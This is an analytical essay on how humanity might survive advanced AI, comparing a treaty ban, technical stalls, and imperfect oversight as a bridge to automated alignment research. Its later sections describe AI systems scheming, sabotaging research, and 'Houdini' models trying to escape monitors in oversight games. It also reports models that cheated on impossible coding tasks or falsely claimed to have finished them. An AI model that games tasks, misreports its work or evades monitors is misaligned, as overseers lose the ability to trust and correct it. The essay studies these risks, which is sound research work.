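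The procedure for ending the ban is much less developed. The articles on duration and revision contain no test that alignment research must pass. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions, including an alignment field with a record of solving problems over many years, a consensus that its methods work, and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders might also want to deal with mass unemployment or the concentration of power first.

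An executive council would decide whether to end the ban. It would initially have two members, the US and China, and act only by consensus, so either country could keep the ban in force alone. A country may leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters. Countries that remain in the treaty may still attack its facilities if it then tries to build superintelligence.

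### Who would solve the problem

MIRI's *The Problem* suggests that alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. MIRI also doubts that a well-funded crash program would help, because too few people can tell a sound solution from one that only looks promising. Whoever ran the program would have to identify those people among many others with strong incentives to oversell their ideas.

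This may explain why, according to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the transition to superintelligence. If the problem is a shortage of people who can recognize a correct solution, creating smarter people addresses it directly, while giving the present researchers more money and time might not.

Engineering people able to solve alignment would also be slow. If the engineering has to happen before birth, the first of these researchers would be ready about 25 years after they were born. If developing a safe technique takes five years, the ban has to last 30 years before they contribute anything. Even then, everyone else would have to take their word that superintelligence was now safe, or find a way to check. People able to solve alignment might also be able to find the algorithms that the treaty exists to suppress.

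Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal also faces a political difficulty. Cappelen and colleagues hope that a taboo on dangerous AI research might develop as the taboos on human cloning and eugenics did. Yudkowsky and Soares need the world to adopt the AI taboo while relaxing one very close to those on cloning and eugenics.

### Decades instead of millennia

Cappelen and colleagues' doubts about a cultural plateau concern a ban that lasts thousands of years. People disagree about whether AI threatens humanity. Governments and companies have much to gain from it and are racing one another. The more society depends on AI, the harder it will be to stop. Needing the ban for only a few decades helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

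Making the ban temporary helps little with the disagreement about danger, since the same governments must be convinced on the first day whether a ban lasts 30 years or forever. Cappelen and colleagues quote Amodei as saying in 2024 that there was no emergency yet, only a line on a graph that few people believed in. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor China was worried enough to stop. The planned end to the ban helps more, because people who eventually want superintelligence can still support it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the October statement, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, cites a US poll in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree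 it is safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute released the poll itself, and support for waiting does not imply support for Chinese inspectors in American data centers.

The incentives to build AI also weaken only slightly. Waiting 30 years only postpones the benefits for a country, but for most people now in charge of a government or a company, that is as good as never. The temptation to break the ban might even grow toward the end, because doing so will look less dangerous as alignment research advances, while the reward for being first will be as large as ever.

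Shortening the ban does the most to improve the odds that it lasts until alignment is solved. Even a small yearly chance of collapse becomes a near certainty over thousands of years, but the precedents over decades are encouraging. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. A 1987 treaty between the US and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, also of unlimited duration, lasted 32 years before the US withdrew in 2019, just long enough to cover the 30-year ban.

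These treaties are better evidence that an international ban can last than that it can work perfectly. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. The world has survived these four additional nuclear powers, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it would not survive even one failure of a ban on building it.

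Growing dependence on AI matters more for when a ban starts than for how long it lasts. MIRI warns that shutting down advanced AI services will become more costly as the economy relies on them more, and wants governments to build an "off switch" now, the systems and plans needed to halt frontier AI quickly. The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, so an early ban would take away little that they already depend on.

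This route assumes that researchers will solve alignment within decades, which nobody can guarantee. Suppose the ban has a 1% chance of collapsing in any year and researchers have a steady yearly chance *s* of solving alignment. The chance that the solution comes first is roughly *s* / (*s* + 1%). If the average wait for a solution is 30 years, *s* is about 3.3% and the ban has about a 77% chance of lasting long enough. That chance falls to 50% if the average wait is 100 years and to 25% if it is 300 years. The exit condition shortens the time the ban must last only to the extent that people can solve alignment fairly soon.

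### What could go wrong during the wait

Critics doubt that alignment would be solved under such a ban. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the dangerous systems, which a ban would prevent anyone from building. The draft treaty allows larger training runs for safety evaluations if its technical body approves them, but that body could hardly approve training a superintelligence.

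MIRI's own account of alignment makes this objection harder to answer. MIRI argues that many alignment problems do not appear in weaker systems, and that people can conclusively test a theory of alignment only once, on an AI that could take over. If so, even a long record of success under the ban would cover only weak systems. It is hard to see what scientists could observe that would justify the "broad scientific consensus" needed to end the ban. They would have to rely on theory more than engineers usually do.

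Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. They agree that the first human-level systems might help solve alignment, but these systems might not be able to do so quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. People would also need to know that the systems were either trying to help or safely under control. Scher and colleagues also object to waiting until such systems exist before stopping. Nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a treaty has to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

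*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the team behind the widely read AI takeover scenario *AI 2027*, lies between these positions. In the plan, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the US and China ban runaway growth in AI capability, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment. AI continues to advance in the meantime, enough that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Researchers would have much stronger models to study than under MIRI's treaty, but the world would also have to live with those models. The choice between the two plans depends largely on whether one expects a lack of strong models or a lack of time to hold back alignment research more.

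The ban might also become less effective over time. If restrictions cut algorithmic progress to a tenth of its usual speed, 30 years would still bring three years' worth, enough to make a training run as effective as one 27 times larger at the start of the ban. The treaty's technical body could lower the limits in response, but not forever. Bostrom worries about a ban that lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, when nobody could enforce it any longer. A country that kept its data centers could also break out of the treaty quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories would force a violator to spend perhaps a decade rebuilding. They chose a more permissive treaty because people would lose less under it, and they rely on inspections and the threat of force to compensate for the faster breakout it allows.

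Secret projects would gain the most from any leak, because their rivals would have paused. The draft treaty's executive council acts by consensus, so the US or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and, ultimately, on its willingness to attack the other's data centers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a hidden project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. If they chose to build it, the ban would end before alignment was solved.

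The opposite failure is a ban that never ends. Bostrom thinks this is likelier under a tightly enforced global agreement, because AI development could not continue anywhere else, and likelier still if the ban grew out of a popular movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because each time the planned date for lifting the ban arrives, those in charge may prefer to wait a little longer. Cappelen and colleagues mention that leaders might also want a ban to protect a status quo that favors them. Such leaders would have no reason to lift it when alignment was solved. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty gives governments powers they could abuse, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence.

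A ban that never ends threatens human survival much less than one that ends too soon. A permanent ban would deprive humanity of whatever superintelligence could have offered, including protection against other dangers, but AI would not have destroyed humanity.

### How the horizon changes the label

A ban that works as planned can count as survival by cultural plateau or by alignment, depending on the **horizon**, the length of time over which one judges survival. Suppose a ban lasts 30 years and then gives way to aligned superintelligence. On a 20-year horizon, humanity has survived by cultural plateau, because the ban is still keeping it safe. On a 1,000-year horizon, the plateau has failed, because extremely powerful AI did arrive, and humanity has survived by alignment. The **end state**, the arrangement keeping humanity safe when the horizon is reached, is the ban in the first case and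 aligned AI in the second, although the history is the same.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how this affects an estimate. Suppose governments have a 40% chance of imposing a ban, which would last exactly 30 years. Developers who build extremely powerful AI after the ban have an 80% chance of aligning it. Without a ban, they build it within 20 years and have a 30% chance of aligning it. For simplicity, the example ignores technical plateaus and oversight, and assumes that misaligned AI destroys humanity at once.

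| Outcome | 20-year horizon | 1,000-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Survival by cultural plateau | 40% | 0% |
| Survival by alignment | 18% | 50% |
| Doom | 42% | 50% |

The longer horizon moves the whole 40% out of the plateau row. Alignment gets 32 points, and doom gets the other 8, which represent futures in which the ban ended and the AI that followed was misaligned.

The possibility of a ban lowers P(doom) by 20 points. If governments had no chance of imposing one, alignment would succeed 30% of the time and P(doom) would be 70%. The ban accounts for none of the survival in the right-hand column because the whole 20-point gain appears in the row for alignment.

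## A technical slowdown that later ends

AI progress could slow without anyone choosing it, because developers run short of chips, electricity, money, data or ideas. It would resume if they later found more of whatever was missing. Unlike a ban, a temporary plateau doesn't need governments to agree on it or inspectors to enforce it, and a secret project would face most of the same shortages as everyone else.

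No such stall is under way, and progress has been fast through late 2026. In its second-quarter update, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was advancing at roughly 70–90% of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*, and it moved its forecasts slightly earlier. They had already moved earlier in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You (2026) in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

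Some experts expect a slowdown. Stanford's hundred-year study of AI concluded in November 2026 that scaling is hitting limits, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report*.

### What could run short

A shortage of money may be the first thing to slow AI progress. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems has grown about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies spend more. A dollar buys only about 1.4 times as much compute each year. If the trend continued, the largest training system, which cost about $25 billion in 2026, would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubts that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more capable by then.

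If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years, until about 2050. A commenter on the post thinks that growing chip production would keep the rate nearer 1.56-fold, in which case it would take about 17 years.

Mathis (2026), in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, describes investors who still believe in AI but are pulling back funding. However, the AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years. The group expects growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year, which is still much faster than training costs have been rising.

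Even with enough money, construction takes time. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A company can buy chips in about six months, but a very large data center takes two to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors also want to see results from one round of building before they pay for the next, so the delays add up. If the earlier trend had continued, a company would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI estimates that this will happen around 2035, though it accepts that a government in a hurry could shorten the wait.

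Analysts disagree about which shortage will matter most. Goldman Sachs has warned that the US power grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck (Mills, 2026, *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*). Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026, *Datacenters 2027*) reply that more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity is already at an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027. They think the shortage could move to chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more (Scientific American, *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*).

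The leading developers have also relied on two sources of growth in computing power that cannot continue indefinitely. One is longer training runs, which have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach their maximum useful length, about nine months, around 2027. The other is taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled, according to Epoch AI. Once the leaders have most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's total.

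Data could run short at about the same time. Nesov estimates that a model trained on a $140 billion system might ideally need 1,400 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models learn from. Developers might have only about 100 trillion tokens of usable text and would have to repeat it 14 times. Experiments suggest that repeating text about five times works nearly as well as using new text, but that further repetition helps less.

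A shortage of ideas is harder to forecast. Developers have so far found new ways to turn compute into better models, such as training them longer on practical tasks and letting them use more computation while answering. Nesov worried in 2025 that training models to reason might only bring out abilities they already had. Progress since then makes that limit look less serious.

### How long the delay might be

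*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of how slower compute growth would affect AI progress. It measures progress by how many hours a person would need for the software tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 this task length doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

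In their model, compute helps in two ways. It trains larger models, and it pays for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In the long run this gives:

growth rate of task length = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of compute

Here *γ* is how strongly task length responds to training compute, and *λ*/*β* is how strongly algorithms respond to compute used for experiments. With the paper's figures of about 0.45 and 0.95, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies task length by nearly eight. Because both values are constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. The doubling time would rise from seven months to 14, and going from tasks of one working day to one working month would take about five years instead of two and a half.

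Whitfill and colleagues then apply the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. They project that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and that 80% reliability will be delayed by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

The evidence for the constant *γ* is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes, and found a good fit, with a slight leveling off at the top. If returns do diminish, the delays are longer. They also assume that compute, not labor, limits research, which excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research enough to make up for a shortage of chips.

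The opposite assumption gives a much shorter delay. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa of the evaluation group METR, also assumes that compute growth slows after 2029. But as AI takes over more research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. When AI can do half the tasks, people have twice as much time for each remaining one, and when it can do 99%, a hundred times as much. In the median run, AI reaches 99% in 2032 despite slower compute growth.

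Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, and its inputs are mostly educated guesses. Still, the date in the model moves past 2036 only under one of two sets of conditions. In the first, automation is slow and returns to research diminish steeply. In the second, growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better design for AI systems, and developers have no useful new way to spend their resources.

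A shortage of one thing is therefore more likely to slow AI than to stop it. The delay could last many years if shortages become severe before AI can do most AI research. Otherwise, AI may find ways around them.

### Safety work during a stall

Nobody would know in advance how long a stall would last, whereas people who choose a pause can decide its length. People might also be unsure for a while whether a stall had begun. A commenter on Nesov's post expects that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032.

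Suppose a stall has a 10% chance of ending in any year, and so lasts ten years on average. A safety project that needs ten years has about a 35% chance of finishing before the stall ends. If researchers would take 30 years on average to solve alignment, they have roughly a 25% chance of doing so in time. Under a ban with a 1% yearly chance of collapse, they would have a 77% chance.

How a stall ends depends on its cause. New power plants and chip factories take years to build, so people could see the end of either shortage coming. A shortage of ideas could end with a single discovery. If the price of compute kept falling at Nesov's rate during a ten-year shortage of ideas, the discoverer could buy 29 times as much compute for the same money as at the start. Bostrom fears the same overhang after a deliberate pause, but here there would be less warning. A financial crash could also leave many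 chips unused until investors returned.

Safety research might slow too. Whitfill and colleagues point out that growth in compute and research staff would plausibly slow together, because the same investment pays for both. Much safety research also depends on that investment. Gan's learn-then-replay policy requires laboratories to move compute to safety, but a laboratory short of chips would have little to move. Customers would also be competing for those chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that global capacity to run AI models is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand may be growing about tenfold. A company under financial pressure might well serve paying customers first.

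A shortage of ideas could have the opposite effect. Researchers who saw no promising way to make AI more capable might turn to making it safer, and they would have plenty of compute to work with.

The models available during a stall may also be too weak to help much with safety research. If AI development stalls well before AGI, safety researchers get extra years but not the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects once AGI exists. If it stalls later, the models would be more useful to them but also more dangerous.

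Public concern could fade as well. A deliberate pause starts because enough people are worried, whereas a stall would make those who warned of rapid progress look wrong, even if they were wrong only about the date. Governments might drop their plans for AI and have to start again when progress resumed. But a stall might also be a good time to negotiate a ban, because companies that cannot build more powerful systems give up little by promising not to.

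The main benefit of a stall is time to understand existing systems. Safety teams could study one generation of models for years, find rare failures and see whether their fixes lasted. Their results would be less likely to go out of date before anyone used them. Legislators could write rules for systems that would still be in use when the rules took effect, and regulators could train inspectors.

The state hazard from existing systems could still grow while the step hazard was paused. Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to catch up quickly with today's best ones as developers make them more efficient. If that continued during a chip shortage, more people could use dangerous capabilities each year even though the best models had stopped improving.

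A year-long stall would probably help alignment less than a deliberate pause of the same length, because nobody would have planned the alignment research or moved resources to it. But a stall could last much longer than any pause a single company could sustain.

### Why most stalls count as failures

Cappelen and colleagues remark that the limits of current methods may matter for decades rather than millennia, and this applies to every shortage described above. A chip factory takes about five years to build, and even the 22 years of slow growth in Nesov's calculation are less than 1% of three thousand years. Like a temporary ban, a stall could count as survival by plateau over ten years but not over a few thousand.

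Evidence that AI is about to stall is therefore only weak evidence for a technical plateau in their sense. Showing that a barrier is permanent requires a different kind of argument. They discuss the argument that superintelligence may be impossible or even incoherent, because intelligence consists of many abilities, such as learning and creativity, which may not add up to one quantity that a machine could have far more of than a person. They reply with Bostrom's example of a mind that thinks the same thoughts as a human but a trillion times faster. In any case, AI might threaten humanity without being superintelligent.

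Cappelen and colleagues write that a technical plateau requires very little of us, because nobody can build the dangerous systems. This is true only if the barrier is permanent. If the stall is temporary, people have to use the time to prepare for its end.

It is not always clear whether a stall is technical. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues imagine AI research struggling because of a lack of funding and the culture of the field, and say one could call this a technical or a cultural plateau. If the money later returns and extremely powerful AI follows, the label makes no difference, because the plateau has failed either way.

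Forecasters who treat a temporary stall as a permanent barrier can greatly underestimate P(doom). The moderate optimist gives a technical plateau a 50% chance. Suppose 45 of those 50 percentage points represent stalls that end within a few decades, leaving 5% for a permanent barrier. If the other three routes still have a 50% chance each, P(doom) is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 11.9%, instead of 6.25%. Safety work during the stalls could lower this figure, but it would return to 6.25% only if humanity survived in every future with a stall.

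## Imperfect oversight as a bridge to aligned systems

Pauses, bans and stalls hold back AI capability while people work on safety. Another plan lets capability grow and uses AI to work on safety. People supervise AI systems they cannot fully trust, use them to do alignment research, and hand over more of the work as the research yields systems they can trust. Oversight has to work only until this research produces aligned systems.

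In this plan, alignment succeeds because oversight worked first. Cappelen and colleagues' calculation puts alignment first, so oversight matters only if alignment fails.

### How the plan developed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* already treated capability control, which limits what a superintelligent system can do, as a temporary and auxiliary measure at best. Examples include sealing the system off from the outside world and setting tripwires that shut it down if it misbehaves. Bostrom distinguished these measures from motivation selection, which shapes the system's goals. Unless people mean to keep a superintelligence locked up forever, they eventually have to get those goals right.

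In July 2023, OpenAI proposed that AI should do much of the alignment research. It set up a "superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, and committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike explained that the team would train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI hoped to finish by mid-2027. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left, but work on the idea continued.

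The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed automated alignment research in a series of essays in 2025. In *AI for AI safety*, he called it the most important way to use AI to make AI safe. In the next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he examined how it might work or fail. His milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike and uses for AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

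Carlsmith argues for aiming first at an automated researcher because building one cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which would itself qualify. Anyone who thinks people could align superintelligence unaided should therefore think they could also build the automated researcher. If people couldn't align superintelligence unaided, they might still be able to build the researcher and get its help with the rest.

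He also expects someone to have capable enough AI in time. An AI able to take control from humanity could probably do top-level alignment research too, and would eventually need to, so that its successors shared its goals. The harder question is whether people can safely get that research out of it.

People can stay involved after the milestone is reached. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point when humans no longer do anything meaningful to ensure that the research is safe or good. Before then, they could let automated research run without approving every step, check the results as they come in, and intervene when they find a problem.

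*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) criticizes the plan, which it describes as a chain of AI agents. The first, Agent 0, must not be **scheming**, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Agent 0 and human researchers develop ways to align Agent 1 and estimate the chance that it is scheming. If that chance is low enough, Agent 1 joins the research and helps to assess Agent 2. People delegate more in each round. The hope is that each agent will be able to align the next if the next is only slightly more capable.

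### Objections to lasting oversight

Cappelen and colleagues make three objections to permanent oversight. An earlier version appears in Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's *AI Safety* (2024), which also argues that safety measures may postpone a failure until it is worse.

The first is **Bottlenecking**, the problem that supervisors and switches are fallible. Regulators and programmers are fallible too, so most safety methods leave some risk.

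The **Perfection Barrier** is the problem that oversight must be almost perfect to last thousands of years, because small risks add up. Each improvement is also harder than the last. Keeping a system safe takes precise control, while a crude, untargeted action can cause harm.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that new capabilities will outrun safety methods from time to time, which they call **Equilibrium Fluctuation**. Even if safety is usually ahead, they argue, these dangerous periods eventually add up to a high chance of destruction. This is their answer to the objection that more capable AI will also be better at safety work, and so might reduce the risk faster than new capabilities add to it.

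They also argue that oversight has no stable stopping point. As long as AI systems remain safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful. Developers may also find that giving up a little control brings a large increase in power, and over the centuries someone is likely to make that trade-off.

### Ten years instead of a thousand

To help assess how much of this applies to oversight used as a bridge, the table shows the chance that oversight fails at least once at each of three hypothetical levels of hazard.

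| Hazard per year | 10 years | 30 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | over 99.99% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | over 99.99% |

At 1% a year, oversight will almost certainly fail within a thousand years but has about a 90% chance of lasting ten.

The Perfection Barrier is therefore a much smaller obstacle. Bottlenecking still applies, since supervisors make mistakes in every decade, but people can tolerate a higher rate of mistakes. Even so, a 9.6% chance of destroying humanity is very high. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that the US requires nuclear reactors to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. A 1% annual hazard is a hundred times higher, and the accident would be far worse, so the bridge makes sense only if the alternatives are even more dangerous.

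The shorter span weakens Equilibrium Fluctuation much less, because it depends less on how many years pass than on how many new capabilities appear. A ten-year bridge during rapid progress could involve more new capabilities than a century of slower progress. Suppose each new generation of AI brings a step hazard of 3%. If a new generation arrives every two years, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 14%. If one arrives every six months, the chance is 46%. Neither figure includes the state hazard in the table.

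Engels and colleagues describe this kind of repeated risk with a **control half-life**, the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to 50%. If each round of oversight fails with probability *p* and rounds come *τ* years apart, then:

control half-life = *τ* × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*)

With a 3% risk per round, the half-life is about 11 years if rounds come every six months and about 46 years if they come every two years. Spacing out the rounds could therefore make the bridge much safer without better oversight, provided the extra waiting did not add too much state hazard.

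Some hope that AI will make oversight steadily safer. If the hazard began at 1% a year and fell by a fifth every year, the total risk would never exceed 5%, so oversight could last indefinitely. Cappelen and colleagues object that the hazard will not fall so smoothly, and that a few jumps would be enough to push the total risk above that limit.

The lack of a stopping point also matters when imperfect oversight is only meant to last until people can build aligned systems. They must be able to delay the next step in AI development until their safety methods are ready, though they don't have to stop development forever. Delaying could be especially hard while several companies are competing. Using AI for alignment research adds to the temptation to move ahead, because a more capable model would do that research better.

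Even if the bridge succeeds, someone still has to align each new generation of AI for thousands of years after the hand-over. Cappelen and colleagues note that Bottlenecking and the Perfection Barrier are problems for alignment too. The plan's supporters have to hope that aligned systems will be much better at alignment than people are, or will be able to restrain any misaligned systems that appear.

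### Weaker systems supervising stronger ones

If AI systems become more capable than their supervisors, people will need help checking them. **Scalable oversight** is the attempt to let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists methods such as having AI systems debate each other and having models criticize their own answers. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include scalable oversight in a broad version of the oversight route. They suggest judging its prospects by its record so far, and cite the study by Engels and colleagues.

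That study set language models against each other in four games in which a "Houdini" tries to escape oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it. The researchers used the results to give each model an Elo rating in each role. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in eleven. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

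The table shows how often the researchers estimate that oversight would succeed when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% | Both sides improve, Guards faster |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters do not |
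| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% | Guards improve, Houdinis barely |

The result for Debate is worse than it looks, since a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin. The estimates for all four games fall further as the gap grows.

The last column is more encouraging. In three of the games, greater ability helps the Guard more than the Houdini. Backdoor Code is the exception, but the more capable Houdinis there were only more likely to write a program that worked, not better at hiding their flaws.

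These success rates are projected from lines fitted to the game results. They also assume that Guards can work in stages, which the researchers call **nested scalable oversight**. A trusted model first checks a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger model becomes the Guard for the next stage, much as Agent 0 helps to assess Agent 1.

Dividing oversight into stages helps only when supervisors already have an advantage over systems of about their own ability. Suppose a Guard catches an equally capable Houdini 99% of the time but has to supervise one that is 800 points stronger, and that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. A single attempt would succeed 50% of the time. With five stages of 160 points, each would succeed about 97.5% of the time and all five about 88% of the time. With twenty stages, the chance of overall success falls to 78% because there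 are more chances to fail. Now suppose neither side has an advantage at equal ability and the Houdini is 400 points stronger. A single attempt would succeed 9% of the time, and two stages of 200 points would both succeed only 6% of the time.

The 9.4% for Wargames is not an estimate of the chance that a real bridge to aligned systems would succeed. The models dated from early 2025 and played simple games in which a loss is not a catastrophe. The researchers also tested only single stages, so they couldn't observe how a mistake in one stage might affect the next. The Houdinis were instructed to work against the Guards, whereas Carlsmith's plan requires people to judge research at the level of top human experts, preferably from systems that are not scheming. That should be easier than catching a much stronger opponent. The study is most relevant to the case where the AI doing the research is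 secretly hostile.

Carlsmith sees three ways to cope with that case. Scheming might not arise in the systems people want to use, or people might detect and prevent it. Otherwise, they would have to get good research from systems that are scheming, which he finds quite scary. Such systems could sabotage the work or hold back their best ideas.

### How far along the plan is

AI systems already do a good deal of research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of the tasks given to the company's agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of the time at writing code for inference (running finished models).

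These figures measure AI research in general. They show that the labor the plan needs is arriving quickly, but that labor can also speed up capability research. In Carlsmith's most frightening scenarios, AI greatly accelerates capability work while safety still depends on scarce, slow humans.

Capability research may also be easier to automate than alignment research. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that people can ultimately judge capability progress by objective measures such as revenue, but must rely on fallible human judgment to evaluate alignment. Capability researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. If this difference is inherent to the two fields, more effort on automated alignment will not remove it.

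In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, the present low risk is weak evidence of how well oversight would work as a bridge, when the systems would be more capable.

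Oversight may also be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A constant hazard of 1% a year could therefore be too optimistic. If the hazard began at 1% and rose by a fifth every year, the risk over ten years would be 23% instead of 9.6%.

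### Research that only looks right

Bowkis and colleagues' main objection would apply even if no AI system were scheming. If automated alignment research failed visibly, people could decide not to build the next system. It would be more dangerous if the research looked convincing but contained errors that nobody found, because people would then deploy a misaligned system believing they had aligned it.

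This could happen because many alignment research tasks have no clear test of success, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely put a very powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and decide how much they can infer from the results about the powerful one.

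Human alignment researchers face the same difficulty, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be harder to catch in research done by AI. When developers train a system to produce work that human reviewers approve, the remaining errors tend to be ones those reviewers miss. The system may also make mistakes that no person would make, so nobody thinks to look for them. Later, its arguments may depend on concepts that people cannot understand.

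Some systems already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from earlier in 2026 in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of cases OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. These errors are fairly easy to catch because the developers know the tasks are impossible, but alignment research often has no known answer to check a model's work against.

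People can also make errors when they combine individually sound studies. Suppose researchers think there is an even chance that a new system is scheming. They run ten studies, and each gives a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and the studies provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5%. AI systems that do research are especially likely to share assumptions if they share the same training, and they can produce far more studies than anyone has time to compare.

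Scientists in other fields have recovered from errors of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. They could be wrong for decades without disaster, but people who overestimate the safety of a powerful AI may not get the chance to correct their mistake.

### Replies to the objection

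Carlsmith agrees that evaluation is a central problem, but thinks some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. Much of it resembles ordinary experimental science, where researchers make predictions, test them and repeat one another's experiments. People have a good record of judging such work, but a much weaker one with what he calls conceptual research, where, as in philosophy, they mostly have to judge arguments by thinking about them.

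He therefore proposes automating experimental research first. AI systems could run a huge number of experiments on how to detect scheming, how to supervise stronger systems, and how models behave in unfamiliar situations. People would then be better able to judge conceptual research when they automated that too. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that even experimental work requires many judgment calls, such as which behaviors to test for and how much a result on a weak model reveals about a strong one.

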